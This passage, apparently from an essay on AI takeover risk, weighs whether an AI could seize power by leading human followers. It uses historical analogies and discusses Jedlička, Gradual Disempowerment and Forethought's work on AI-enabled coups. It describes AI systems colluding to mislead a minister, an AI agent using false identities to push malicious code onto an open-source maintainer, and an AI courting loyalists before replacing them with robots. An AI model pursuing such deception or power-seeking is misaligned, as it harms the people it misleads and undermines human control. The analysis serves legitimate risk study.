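Even the most successful human conquerors eventually die. After Alexander the Great died at 32, his generals fought over his empire and divided it. People couldn't count on outliving an AI ruler, though its controller might replace it with a newer model.

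Rival AI systems might react faster than rival politicians. If one system misled a minister, a competing system could tell her so. If every party had equally persuasive AI, none would gain much advantage from it. But this protection would fail if the systems cooperated, or if the minister trusted the one misleading her.

The conquistadors' history shows the risk of relying on divisions among newcomers. The Aztecs and Incas lost even though the Spanish also fought each other. The force that Cortés defeated on the coast was Spanish and had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war in Peru.

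Individual people can also refuse to cooperate with a machine. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in August 2026 that the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code despite pressure from an AI agent using false identities. That maintainer could block the change alone, but a political leader can usually succeed even if many people refuse.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects much wider resistance. He criticises recent accounts of AI risk for treating the public as onlookers while machines gradually take control. Disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised revolt, from the Luddites to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when English farm workers smashed threshing machines. He also points to recent hunger strikes against AI development and to the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won limits on the use of AI.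 Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than nineteenth-century labourers did.

Jedlička concedes that the early machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Resistance could also produce supporters for an AI leader. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers and firms whose income depends on AI, opposed by people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. The loyalists would be obvious candidates for an AI that wanted followers, and a common enemy might bind them more closely to it.

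Expectations could help or hurt an AI's movement. Jedlička compares their effect to a bank run, in which customers who fear that the bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. If people expected the movement to win, some would join early to be on the winning side. Others might try to destroy it while they still could. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" because people's anticipation of very advanced AI could cause it before such AI exists.

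He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which have very different laws and institutions. An AI that gained control of one country would face others where humans had kept more power. Those countries might contain it, as Napoleon's enemies eventually contained him, or they might hand more power to their own AI systems to compete.

### When human followers matter less

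In 1812 the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites. The soldiers obeyed, but they could have refused, and a government that depends on human soldiers has to take that possibility into account.

This dependence is the main reason to think that whoever directs people has power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need their labour, taxes and military service. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other states might become less responsive too. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would also make it harder for soldiers to refuse orders and for citizens to revolt.

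Suppose, for example, that half of a country's human workers go on strike. If people do all of the work, output falls by about half. If machines do nine tenths of it, output falls by about 5 per cent. The union leader may have as many followers as before, and they may be just as loyal, but she has lost most of her power.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to people who seize power with AI. AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers that person would otherwise need, including those who supported the coup. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

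Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt and assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent it. His historical examples can't settle whether they would, because the examples all come from times when governments needed human soldiers. People who revolt while the army is still human have some chance that it will join them or stand aside, but they lose that chance if they wait until machines have replaced the soldiers.

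The first claim is true today but may not stay true. An AI that needed no human workers or soldiers wouldn't have to lead anyone, and neither would a person who controlled such an AI. This weakens the argument that an AI would take over by leading people, but it doesn't make a takeover less likely. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if no AI were trying to gain power, because firms and governments would keep replacing people with cheaper and better machines.

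Leading people would be most useful to an AI while it was capable enough to lead but still needed people to do physical work. No one knows how long that period might last. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what a highly persuasive AI would do with its power if it couldn't run civilisation without people. Another replies that it would encourage people to build robots that could replace them.

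Followers who foresaw this would have less reason to believe the AI's promises, since a leader has less to lose by cheating people it may soon stop needing. Cortés's allies had a similar problem because the Spaniards needed them much less once Tenochtitlan had fallen. According to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies and took control of the whole region. People who expected robots to replace them would be wise to demand a share of control over the robots before agreeing to follow an AI.
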